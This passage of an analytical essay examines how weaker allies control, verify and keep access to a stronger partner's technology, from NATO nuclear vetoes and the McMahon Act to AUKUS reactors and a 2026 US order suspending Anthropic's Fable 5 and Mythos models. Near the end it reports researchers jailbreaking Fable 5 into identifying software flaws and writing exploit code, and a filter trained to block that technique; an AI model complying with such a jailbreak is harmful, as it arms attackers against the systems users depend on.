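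The host does gain some safety, because the lock also restrains American soldiers on its territory. Engineers could in principle design a lock that needed a code from each government, and the same idea appears in proposals for locking AI models.

### What the hosts of NATO's bombs can refuse

The roughly 100 American bombs now in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey have permissive action links. A host country's power to stop their use depends mostly on who would fly them. Majnemer compares three bases, two of them in the same country.

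| Base | Bombs | Who would deliver them | What the host could physically refuse | What the United States could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian crews in Italian aircraft | To fly the mission | Bring in American aircraft, or fly the bombs out |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American crews stationed there | Use of its airspace, and free movement on the ground | Take off despite the refusal, unless Italy obstructs the aircraft |
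| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American crews, who must first fly in | Entry to its airspace and the base | Try to move the bombs to another country |

At Ghedi, Italy could refuse simply by ordering its pilots to stay on the ground. At Aviano the Americans have both the bombs and the aircraft, so Italy would have to block a runway or close its airspace to an ally. Turkey is in between, because it does not allow the United States to station aircraft permanently at Incirlik and could turn arriving aircraft away before they reached the bombs. But it would still have to act against American forces, as would Italy if the Americans sent their own aircraft to Ghedi. Majnemer considers it unclear whether a host would be willing or able to act against them.

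Italy's written rights over the use of American weapons on its soil were stronger than its physical means of stopping it. In January 1962 it obtained an agreement that the decision to use them would be taken "only in agreement" between the two governments. Washington had earlier told its embassy in Rome to dissuade the Italians from seeking such language in the weapons storage agreement, according to instructions published by the National Security Archive. Under the texts in the American Embassy in Rome's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962), the Americans had custody of the weapons and maintained them, while Italy guarded the outside of the storage sites and transported the weapons within the country. Italy could therefore have refused to move them. Only the Jupiter missiles, which the United States removed in 1963, had a physical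 dual-key system.

Canada's right to consent had an exception that covered the most likely use. In January 1963 the opposition leader, Lester Pearson, promised Canadians that, although the Americans might control the trigger, Canada would have a finger "on the safety catch". As prime minister later that year, he obtained a rule that both governments must authorise use. The Canadian military had objected that this rule suited offensive weapons but not air-defence weapons, which had to be fired while Soviet bombers were overhead. A 1965 exception largely met the objection by letting the joint commander act alone in an emergency. Emergencies included a Soviet attack on North America or another NATO member, which was the main situation for which Canada had the weapons.

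Under NATO's current rule, the Nuclear Planning Group must approve a nuclear mission by consensus. This appears to give a say to every member except France, which is not in the group. But a member without bombs on its soil has little power to enforce that say. Several such countries, including Poland and the Czech Republic, would support a mission with refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences. They could withhold that help, but American forces could provide it instead. In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the host country and the country delivering the weapon, but this was not a formal veto.

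In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters and join this mission, with RAF pilots carrying American bombs. In the 1980s Britain had declined to pay for the missiles that would have come with a second key. Britain would own the F-35As and employ their pilots, so a prime minister could stop a British sortie by keeping the aircraft on the ground. The pilots could not use the bombs unless the American president released them, and the president could still send American aircraft instead.

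In coalition air campaigns with conventional weapons, this kind of refusal is known as the red card. A country's representative at the headquarters that assigns targets can withhold its aircraft or bases from a particular strike, for instance because the country's lawyers consider the target unlawful. This may not stop the strike, because the commander can give the target to another country's aircraft. Refusing the use of territory has the same limitation. In April 1986, American bombers flew from Britain, with Thatcher's consent, to attack Libya. France and Spain refused to let them cross their airspace, but the bombers took a much longer route and carried out the attack.

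A red card keeps a country out of an attack but does not stop the attack. That may be enough for a government worried about its legal responsibility for an air strike. It is less useful to a country hosting a nuclear weapon because, as Majnemer notes, an enemy might retaliate against the country the weapon came from whether or not its government had agreed.

### Consensus against credibility

The trade-off Majnemer describes between a real allied veto and a credible deterrent gets worse as more governments can refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to nuclear use in a given crisis, independently of the others. The chance that two governments would both agree is 0.95², or about 90 per cent. The chance that all 31 members of the Nuclear Planning Group would agree is 0.95³¹, or about 20 per cent.

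Real governments would not decide independently, because they would see the same attack and talk to one another. The most reluctant member would therefore matter more than the number of members. Majnemer sees reasons to expect the hosts to be reluctant. They are far from NATO's eastern border, and in one survey most German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even in reply to a Russian nuclear strike. Poland and the Baltic states are more exposed and may care more about credibility than about a veto.

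Lord Strathcona, a defence minister, denied in 1980 that a British key would make much difference to deterrence in either direction. He argued that Moscow already knew nobody could use the missiles without an American decision, and that a key would not change its estimate of the risk. His argument holds if Britain would consent whenever the United States wanted to use the missiles, but then Britain would have no use for a veto. A host benefits from a veto when it would refuse consent, and in those same cases the veto weakens deterrence. The size of this effect depends on the attack. Italy might well consent to nuclear use after an attack on Italy, yet refuse after an attack on Estonia. An Italian veto would then harm Estonia's security more than Italy's.

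The United States also has many nuclear weapons outside Europe, including those on submarines, whose use no host country can veto, so it could still retaliate if a mission from Ghedi were blocked. Supporters of keeping the bombs in Europe answer that losing them would still matter, because these bombs allow a limited response where a larger strike would be disproportionate.

The strongest argument for a veto is that it can make a country more willing to accept the weapons. David Owen, a former foreign secretary, told Parliament in 1983 that Thor's dual key had won the confidence of all parties and most of the public. He cited polls suggesting that a majority would accept cruise missiles on the same terms if arms talks failed. Owen overstated the support for Thor. Anti-nuclear campaigners protested against the missiles, and Labour opposed them as suited only to a first strike. The cruise missiles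 arrived without a second key, even though a poll cited by a Labour MP found 54 per cent opposed and 32 per cent in favour. A second key can win over people who object to foreign control of a weapon, but not those who object to the weapon itself. A determined government can also deploy the weapon without the support of either group.

In Italy and Canada, though, the governments themselves bargained for consent. Majnemer also cites research on South Korea by the political scientist Lauren Sukin, who found that a *more* credible American nuclear commitment can increase public support for a national bomb, because people fear that the United States will use its weapons against their wishes. Giving an ally some control over use might therefore reduce the pressure for it to build its own weapons.

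In March 1983, Denzil Davies, a Labour defence spokesman, asked Heseltine whether a real British power to stop the cruise missiles would defeat the purpose of having them under American control. Heseltine replied that their purpose was to counter the SS-20s, which did not settle whether a British veto would make them less effective.

For most of the Cold War, NATO avoided the same question by being deliberately vague about wartime decisions. Moscow could believe that the Americans would act alone, and European voters that their governments would have to agree. Majnemer notes that both deterrence and the alliance held. But the vagueness reassures a host government only while it trusts the United States to ask for its consent. A government that has lost that trust cannot test its veto before a crisis, and at Aviano it might not find out whether the veto worked until the aircraft took off.

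## When the stronger partner withholds knowledge

A government with a veto must decide when to use it, but its partner may control most of the information it needs. Norland could withhold information about how to build its missile, how the missile performs, or when and why it plans to fire, and each omission would damage a different one of its partner's rights.

If Norland keeps the design to itself, Sund can still object to a launch, but it loses secure access because it cannot repair or replace the missile without Norland. If Norland withholds performance figures, such as the chance of the warhead exploding in a fire, Sund cannot judge the risk it accepted by hosting the missile, and its inspectors have nothing to compare their measurements with. Norland might also teach Sund's engineers everything about the missile but tell Sund nothing about the crisis in which it wants to fire. Sund's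 rights to be consulted and to refuse would then be worth little, because it could not tell whether a request to fire was justified.

A state that knows how to build a weapon can still lack the basic facts it needs to use its partner's weapons. In December 1953 Eisenhower and Churchill discussed supplying American atomic bombs to British aircraft in wartime. Britain had tested its own bomb the year before, but the RAF could not adapt its aircraft without knowing the weights, dimensions and ballistics of the American bombs, and American law restricted that information.

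### The wartime partnership and the McMahon Act

In the first years of the Second World War, British scientists were ahead of the Americans in atomic bomb research. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than the tons others had assumed. *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's wartime contribution, finds that this result increased Britain's influence in discussions with the Americans. When the Americans offered a joint project in August 1941, British officials did not reply. By July 1942 the minister responsible, Sir John Anderson, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge the projects while it still had something to contribute.

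The Quebec Agreement merged the British and American bomb projects in 1943, and British scientists joined the American laboratories, including Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue the cooperation after the war. Roosevelt died seven months later, and when a British field marshal raised the 1944 agreement in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister promised "full and effective" cooperation. In April 1946 Truman told Attlee that this promise did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic energy plant.

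Congress then turned the refusal into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Anyone who disclosed such data to help a foreign nation faced up to 20 years in prison, and a jury could recommend death if the intent was to injure the United States. The Act made no exception for allies. Only international arrangements made after the Act could override it, so Britain could not rely on the wartime promises.

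Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and it took effect at the start of January 1947. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

### Building a bomb without American help

Attlee's government had approved a reactor and a plutonium plant in December 1945. It formally decided to build a bomb on 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act took effect. One official later recalled a meeting in October 1946 at which ministers were about to reject a uranium enrichment plant because of its cost. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late and told them he did not want any successor of his to be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. The official documents record Bevin's views in more measured terms, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the context?* (2022).

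The project cost about 11 per cent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952, according to the UK Defence Journal. An MP recalled in 1956 that Churchill used to accuse Labour of spending £100 million without telling Parliament (Hansard, 1956). Officials briefed Churchill in December 1951 on how the Attlee governments had concealed the cost, according to a British Academy chronology. Churchill's own party also withheld spending figures when its supply minister refused in 1956 to give those for 1951 to 1955.

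Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952. Less than a month later the United States tested a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, which put Britain several years behind again. The congressional committee on atomic energy thought the United States had little to gain by sharing its knowledge with Britain. Britain also produced bombs slowly and had only 14 in 1956.

Congress relaxed the ban a little. Public Law 235 (1951) allowed some restricted data to be shared with other countries. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 went further and allowed the two air forces to start planning for British aircraft to carry American bombs. Neither law gave Britain the weapon designs it wanted.

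The British government decided in July 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb. Its first tests, in the Pacific in the spring of 1957, fell short, but a test on 8 November gave the desired result. *Britain's thermonuclear bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argued that none of Britain's four tests in 1957 was a true hydrogen bomb test, and that they worked as a bluff to win American cooperation. Later histories count the November test as a success, and the American scientists who examined British designs in August 1958 were impressed.

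The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and Macmillan flew to Washington three weeks later. There, two weeks before the successful British test, Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the McMahon Act, which he had thought a terrible piece of legislation for years. The British programme made the change easier to defend, but the shock of Sputnik probably determined its timing.

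### The 1958 agreement and its renewals

The new law, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958), separated kinds of knowledge that the McMahon Act had treated alike. It let the president share the data needed for planning, training, judging enemy forces and building compatible delivery systems with any ally that contributed substantially to the common defence. To receive weapon designs, an ally also had to have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Only Britain qualified, so Congress was offering design knowledge to an ally that had already shown it could develop weapons without it.

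The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the law. In August the Americans disclosed nine weapon designs and the British seven. After a second meeting in September, the British physicist John Corner estimated that his colleagues had gained two years' worth of knowledge. The exchange also cut costs substantially. A British bomb with a warhead based on an American design cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the earlier version with a British warhead.

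A 1959 amendment added nuclear materials and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Over the next two decades Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's yield.

In return, Britain gave up some of its freedom. The 1958 law required a recipient to guarantee that it would not pass the data on without authority. In 1974 a CIA assessment noted that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology had come from the United States, so Britain could not legitimately share it without American permission. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a September 1987 memo warning the British defence secretary about growing dependence on the United States. The agreement also did not entitle Britain to any particular secret,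 because the party that held the information decided, after consulting the other, whether sharing it was necessary.

Only Article III bis of the agreement, which covers transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, had an end date, and the governments extended it every five or ten years. In 2014 they extended it to 2024. On 25 July 2024 they signed an amendment that deleted the date, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports. The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *USA* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

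The change removed a date on which the supply could lapse, but also a regular occasion for Parliament to examine the terms. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, at first described the amendments as mostly housekeeping, according to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). Under questioning, Pitt-Rashid withdrew the word and conceded that keeping the review clause would be no great disadvantage. Pitt-Rashid also accepted that Britain gained more from the agreement than the United States did, but could not quantify the benefit.

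According to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, the 2024 text confirms that the two governments will settle disagreements by consulting each other, without any outside procedure. If the United States shared less than Britain expected, Britain could therefore complain only to the United States. American law still forbids exchanging restricted data with other countries unless a specific provision of the U.S. Code allows it.

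### The case for secrecy

Congress had evidence that Britain could not keep secrets. Early in 1946, while it was debating the McMahon bill, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal and had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. He received ten years' hard labour. Klaus Fuchs did far more damage. He had belonged to the British team at Los Alamos and had attended a conference there on the hydrogen bomb in April 1946. Fuchs was charged on 3 February 1950 and received a 14-year sentence on 1 March.

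These cases support a general argument for withholding knowledge. Each partner brings in people whom the stronger partner has not chosen and may not be able to vet, and nobody can take back a secret after it leaks. The United States could take back a bomb from a British airfield, but not what Fuchs had learned. The British government accepts this reasoning when it holds the secrets. It has never published some parts of the 1958 agreement because, it says, they might help other states build weapons.

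But the McMahon Act was a poor remedy for these leaks. Both spies had gained access before the Act took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Excluding foreigners would not have been enough, since Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was also passing secrets to Moscow. Secrecy protects a technology best while rivals do not have it. Once the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead in 1957, Congress cared much less about the weaknesses of British security.

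### Whether denial leads to independent programmes

The British case is weak evidence that withholding knowledge drives a partner to build its own weapon. Britain approved its plutonium plant eight months before Truman signed the McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of nuclear knowledge. In 1949 it turned down an American offer to make bombs available if it curtailed its own programme. British officials thought that a first-class power should not "depend on others for weapons of this supreme importance". Sir Leonard Owen, an engineer on the project, did call the Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it forced the British to think for themselves.

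Britain then made a counter-offer to send most of its atomic scientists to the United States and let the Americans manufacture the bombs, provided that Britain received some of them. Truman favoured the plan, but leading members of Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission did not, and Fuchs's arrest ended the talks. The American refusal to share therefore helped keep the British programme fully separate when Britain was prepared to limit it, although the Act did not create Britain's wish for a bomb.

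France also went ahead without American designs. It set up an atomic energy commission in October 1945 and tested an atomic bomb in February 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. It did not get an agreement like Britain's under the "substantial progress" rule. According to Richard Ullman's *The Covert French Connection* (1989), American officials began secretly helping in the 1970s, partly by telling French scientists whether their ideas were on the right track. A partner could thus qualify through its own efforts and still wait more than ten years for help if Washington distrusted its policies.

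Canada is the best comparison, because it had been a partner in the wartime project and lost the same access in 1947. It had uranium, trained scientists and soon a large research reactor, but it did not build a bomb. Sweden went further towards one, then gave up the option in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan both began work towards nuclear weapons and stopped under American pressure. The United States made clear to South Korea in 1975 that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would endanger their alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase early the next year. It stopped because of this threat to its protection. Withholding the technology was not enough by itself, since France was willing to sell it.

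Studies across many countries link outside help to the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", meaning help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or plants to make such material. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found a similar link for civilian nuclear cooperation. States that want a bomb also have more reason to seek help, so neither study completely isolates the effect of the help itself. But both findings count against the idea that withholding help usually backfires.

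Other work suggests that denial has become less effective over time. R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many states could develop gas centrifuges, the machines that now enrich most uranium, without foreign help. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why few have used them to make bombs. Miller found that American sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions had deterred states dependent on the United States from starting one.

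Withholding knowledge therefore mainly makes a bomb slower and more expensive to obtain. Whether a government builds one anyway depends more on its ambitions, its industry and how far it trusts its protector than on what it is denied. Few states have combined these motives and abilities as Britain did in 1947, when it wanted great-power status, had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe.

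### How far the lesson applies to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on AI that draw on this history and found that they disagree about secrecy. In one, Toby Ord points to Soviet spying at Los Alamos and concludes that key ideas about powerful AI would leak at a similar rate. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damages an organisation's own decisions and the trust needed for cooperation. Hatz concludes that the analogy is most useful for its concepts, its warnings and the range of policies it suggests, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

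For AI, the British experience is a warning that a supplier that refuses to share knowledge may lose influence over what its partner does next. It is a weaker guide to what the partner can achieve. Britain tested its first bomb almost six years after formally deciding to build one, and the result was better than the American bombs of 1946. A bomb of that standard could still destroy a city, but an AI model that far behind would be a poor substitute for the latest one. In computer security, even a small gap can matter. The Straits Times gives the example of an attacker with version 5 of a model who finds one more weakness than a defender with version 4.

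However, a weaker partner in AI might catch up by running an open-weight model, an option Britain never had. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who find no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights. Even with a published bomb design, Britain would still have needed plutonium.

### Black-box transfer

A supplier can also share a technology's benefits while keeping its design secret. Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created around 1970, enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These cylinders spin very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Plants in New Mexico and southern France use the same machines under black-box terms, which keep the design secret from the host country. France accepts this even though its own nuclear company bought half of the centrifuge manufacturer in 2006. The United States and France both have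 nuclear weapons, so a state that receives a black box is not necessarily weaker in other respects.

Urenco's governments have a good reason for this caution. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

The operator of such a plant gets enriched uranium for far less electricity than older methods needed. It can measure the uranium going in and coming out, the enrichment level, the power used and how often machines fail. But it cannot examine how the supplier made the rotors, confirm that the supplier has disclosed every known fault, or rule out a hidden feature that has not yet affected the output. It also has to get any replacements from the same supplier.

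The reactors planned for Australia's submarines take this further. Under AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, Australia is to buy three complete American submarines and then build others in Adelaide around British reactors. Commodore Paul Carter, a British official on the programme, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee that Britain would deliver "a fully built power module", with no access to the fuel inside. Australia should not need to open the module during the submarine's life, but must dispose of it safely afterwards.

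Australia gains submarines that can stay at sea for months, and does not have to build a nuclear fuel industry to get them. Naval reactors of this type use highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, so the sealed module also helps reassure other countries. Australian crews will be able to measure power, temperature and radiation, but they will have to trust their suppliers about the fuel's composition, the quality of the work inside and how much life remains. Carter said Australia could call on both suppliers for support. This is useful, but it leaves those two countries to explain any fault in their own product.

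Britain once received a submarine reactor on better terms than Australia's. The 1958 agreement provided for the sale of a complete American reactor for Britain's first nuclear submarine. The British company Rolls-Royce also received the technology, and it will now build the reactors that Australia may not open. Having the design allowed Britain to eventually become a supplier, which Australia cannot do with a sealed module.

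### A veto without information

A numerical example shows the value of knowing a partner's reasons. Suppose Norland must ask Sund's permission for each launch. A justified launch is worth 10 to Sund because it stops an attack, and an unjustified one is worth −40 because it starts a war. Refusing is worth 0. Sund knows from experience that 70 per cent of requests are justified but cannot tell which.

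If Sund always consents, its average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40, or −5. If it always refuses, the result is 0. If Sund has an independent way to check requests, such as its own satellites and analysts, it can consent only when the check finds a request justified. If the check is right 80 per cent of the time for both justified and unjustified requests, Sund approves 80 per cent of the justified launches and 20 per cent of the unjustified ones, and its average result is 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 40, or 3.2.

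| How Sund decides | 70% of requests justified | 90% of requests justified |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Always consents | −5 | 5 |
| Follows the independent test | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Knows the truth each time | 7 | 9 |

Without information, consenting is Sund's better choice only if more than 80 per cent of requests are justified. Below that level a blind veto has some value, but Sund can use it only by refusing every request, including those for launches that would have saved it. At 90 per cent the blind veto adds nothing, because Sund does best to consent every time, but the test still raises its result from 5 to 6.4.

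A poor test may be useless. At 70 per cent, following the test beats always refusing only if the test is right more than about 63 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, it must be right more than about 69 per cent of the time to beat always consenting. The example also leaves out the harm of refusing a justified launch, which could leave Sund undefended. Counting that harm would make a blind veto worth even less.

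All of this assumes the test is independent. If Norland supplies the evidence and wants consent every time, it can report that every launch is justified, and Sund learns nothing. Norland can do even better by being honest most of the time. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this for a general version of the problem.

In an example with 120 requests, 84 are justified and 36 are not. Norland reports all 84 justified cases truthfully, admits that 15 of the others are unjustified, and presents the remaining 21 as justified. Sund therefore consents to 105 launches. It gains 840 (84 × 10) from the justified ones and loses 840 (21 × 40) from the rest. Norland's reports are right in 99 of the 120 cases (82.5 per cent), but Sund is no better off than if it had refused every request. Sund would do better with its own test, even though that test is wrong slightly more often.

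## Access that the stronger partner can withdraw

Australia will possess the reactors it is buying, even though it will not be allowed to open them. A partner that only has access to a technology, or needs the supplier's parts and software, can lose it even after years of smooth cooperation. How much this matters depends on how long the system keeps working without the supplier's help. If Norland ended its support, a missile that kept working for two years would give Sund time to mend the relationship, find another supplier or build a replacement. If the missile stopped working the same day, Sund would have to give way or do without it.

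### How long a system works without its supplier

Access to a hosted AI model, which runs on the supplier's computers, can end within seconds. The customer keeps the text and code that the model has already produced but cannot stockpile the ability to produce more, a limit that Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives*, a guide for mid-sized countries that buy AI from abroad.

The F-35, an American fighter that many allies fly, would remain usable for longer if the United States withdrew its support. Allied governments own their aircraft and employ the pilots, and in March 2025 the Pentagon office running the programme denied rumours of a "kill switch". But the aircraft recognises enemy radars by comparing their signals with a data file, and most allies depend on laboratories in Florida for these files. Allies also manage maintenance through an American computer system and draw many spare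 parts from a shared pool. Without this support, the aircraft would still fly, but it would gradually get worse at recognising threats, and mechanics would have to strip some aircraft to repair others. For a fleet in regular use, the decline would probably take months.

Britain's Trident missiles are harder to classify. Britain builds the submarines and warheads, but the missiles come from a common stock that the US Navy maintains at Kings Bay, Georgia. Britain paid for a share of this stock, though people often call the arrangement a lease. British submarines return missiles for servicing and collect others.

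Britain has operational independence with Trident, meaning it can fire the missiles without American permission. The prime minister authorises a launch, the order travels over British communications, and the missile needs no American code. It steers by its own instruments and the stars, so the United States could not disable it by switching off navigation satellites. Sir Michael Quinlan, formerly the senior official at the Ministry of Defence, told a parliamentary committee in 2006 that in the last resort Britain could launch whether or not the Americans agreed.

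That independence would not last without American help, because Britain has no plant of its own for overhauling the missiles. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, concluded in 2014 that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the force would probably survive for months rather than years. That timescale is the commission's judgement, and missiles already aboard a submarine would not all fail at once.

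| System | How long it works without the supplier | What the user still has | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | Seconds | Past answers | Everything |
| F-35 | Probably months | Aircraft, pilots, spares in stock | Threat data and parts |
| Trident | Months, perhaps longer | Loaded submarines and British warheads | Missile servicing |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Years, while the computers last | The weights | Nothing soon, but newer models overtake it |

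If the stronger partner withdraws support, a nuclear deterrent that keeps working for a few months may be enough, since a crisis in which Britain needed the missiles would probably be over by then. An electricity company that relies on a hosted model to detect intruders in its network would be at risk the same day it lost access.

### Skybolt and the Jupiters

The United States withdrew two weapons from allies in the winter of 1962–63, without intending to punish them in either case. Britain had cancelled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers. In November 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel Skybolt, which was expensive and had failed its early tests. The Americans had other missiles, but Britain had planned its nuclear force around Skybolt.

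Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December. Kennedy offered to share the cost of finishing Skybolt, but Macmillan held out for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and got it. In return, Britain agreed to assign its Polaris force to NATO, except when "supreme national interests" were at stake. Polaris was a better weapon than Skybolt, but Britain had already given up its own missile, so it had to rely on Kennedy's willingness to help.

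Turkey did worse. It hosted 15 American Jupiter missiles under a two-key system, which let it block a launch but not the missiles' removal. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Jupiters be removed in exchange for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept the bargain secret. Turkish officials had opposed any such trade and did not know about this one. American officials told them, truthfully, that the Jupiters were obsolete and that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would protect Turkey better, but did not mention the bargain. The last missiles left in April 1963.

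### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. By early June the members of this programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access. The countries included France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

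Accounts differ on what European public bodies received. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to a newer model, Mythos 5, on 2 June. But Anthropic's announcement that day concerned Mythos Preview and named neither body, and Mythos 5 came out a week later. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May and that the two then negotiated terms for months. ENISA therefore probably lost the prospect of using Mythos in June, rather than access it already had.

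Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It made no exception for allies. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

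The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

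Anthropic disputed that this justified the order. It said the technique worked only for a narrow set of requests and that the model had done only routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but its comparison suggests that withdrawing Fable 5 took little capability away from attackers who could use other models.

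Developers' automated work immediately froze halfway through tasks, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit in France that month but did not discuss the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by RUSI, a British defence institute.

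Washington relaxed the restrictions for Americans first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions* reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, while other organisations still needed a licence. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, which is probably why some accounts say the controls ended on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations.

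By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised American officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research, which gave the United States more say over future models. Allied governments gained no comparable rights from the settlement, although the order had cut off their citizens too.

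### What allies obtained afterwards

The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Emirati minister Omran Sharaf asked for trusted partners to be part of the process so that controls are not simply "imposed". European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU would step up its talks with Anthropic and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model in the meantime.

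Before the NATO summit planned for 7 and 8 July in Ankara, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European governments were demanding access to the American models while building their own military AI. Stanciuc expected the official proceedings to barely mention the subject, but Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said NATO had to adapt because AI was fundamentally changing the threats it faced.

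In mid-July the American broadcaster CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of organisations allowed to use their strongest security models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Access was still uneven in September, when ENISA finally received Mythos 5 but neither it nor Britain's testing institute got the newer Mythos 5.1.

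By November allies had much wider access to OpenAI's security models. Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) lists NATO's communications agency, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users. NATO was processing up to 300 billion tokens, or small pieces of text, in a month. ENISA had used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and Polish researchers had found six in a widely used operating system for network equipment. The wider access made the allies safer, but it also gave them more to lose if Washington issued another order.

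### Influence without a cutoff

A supplier can gain influence from its power to withdraw a technology even if it never uses that power or threatens to. Suppose Norland asks Sund to drop a law that Norland's companies dislike. Keeping the law is worth 8 to Sund, and access to Norland's AI models is worth 100. If Sund sees a 10 per cent chance that Norland would retaliate by cutting off the models, the expected loss from refusing is 10, so Sund drops the law. If Sund comes to rely on the models so heavily that access is worth 300, then at the same 10 per cent risk it will give up anything worth less than 30.

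Sund's other rights can lose value in the same way. It may have a veto over missile launches from its territory but hesitate to use it if the same partner runs the software that protects its power stations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes this as keeping formal sovereignty while losing practical control.

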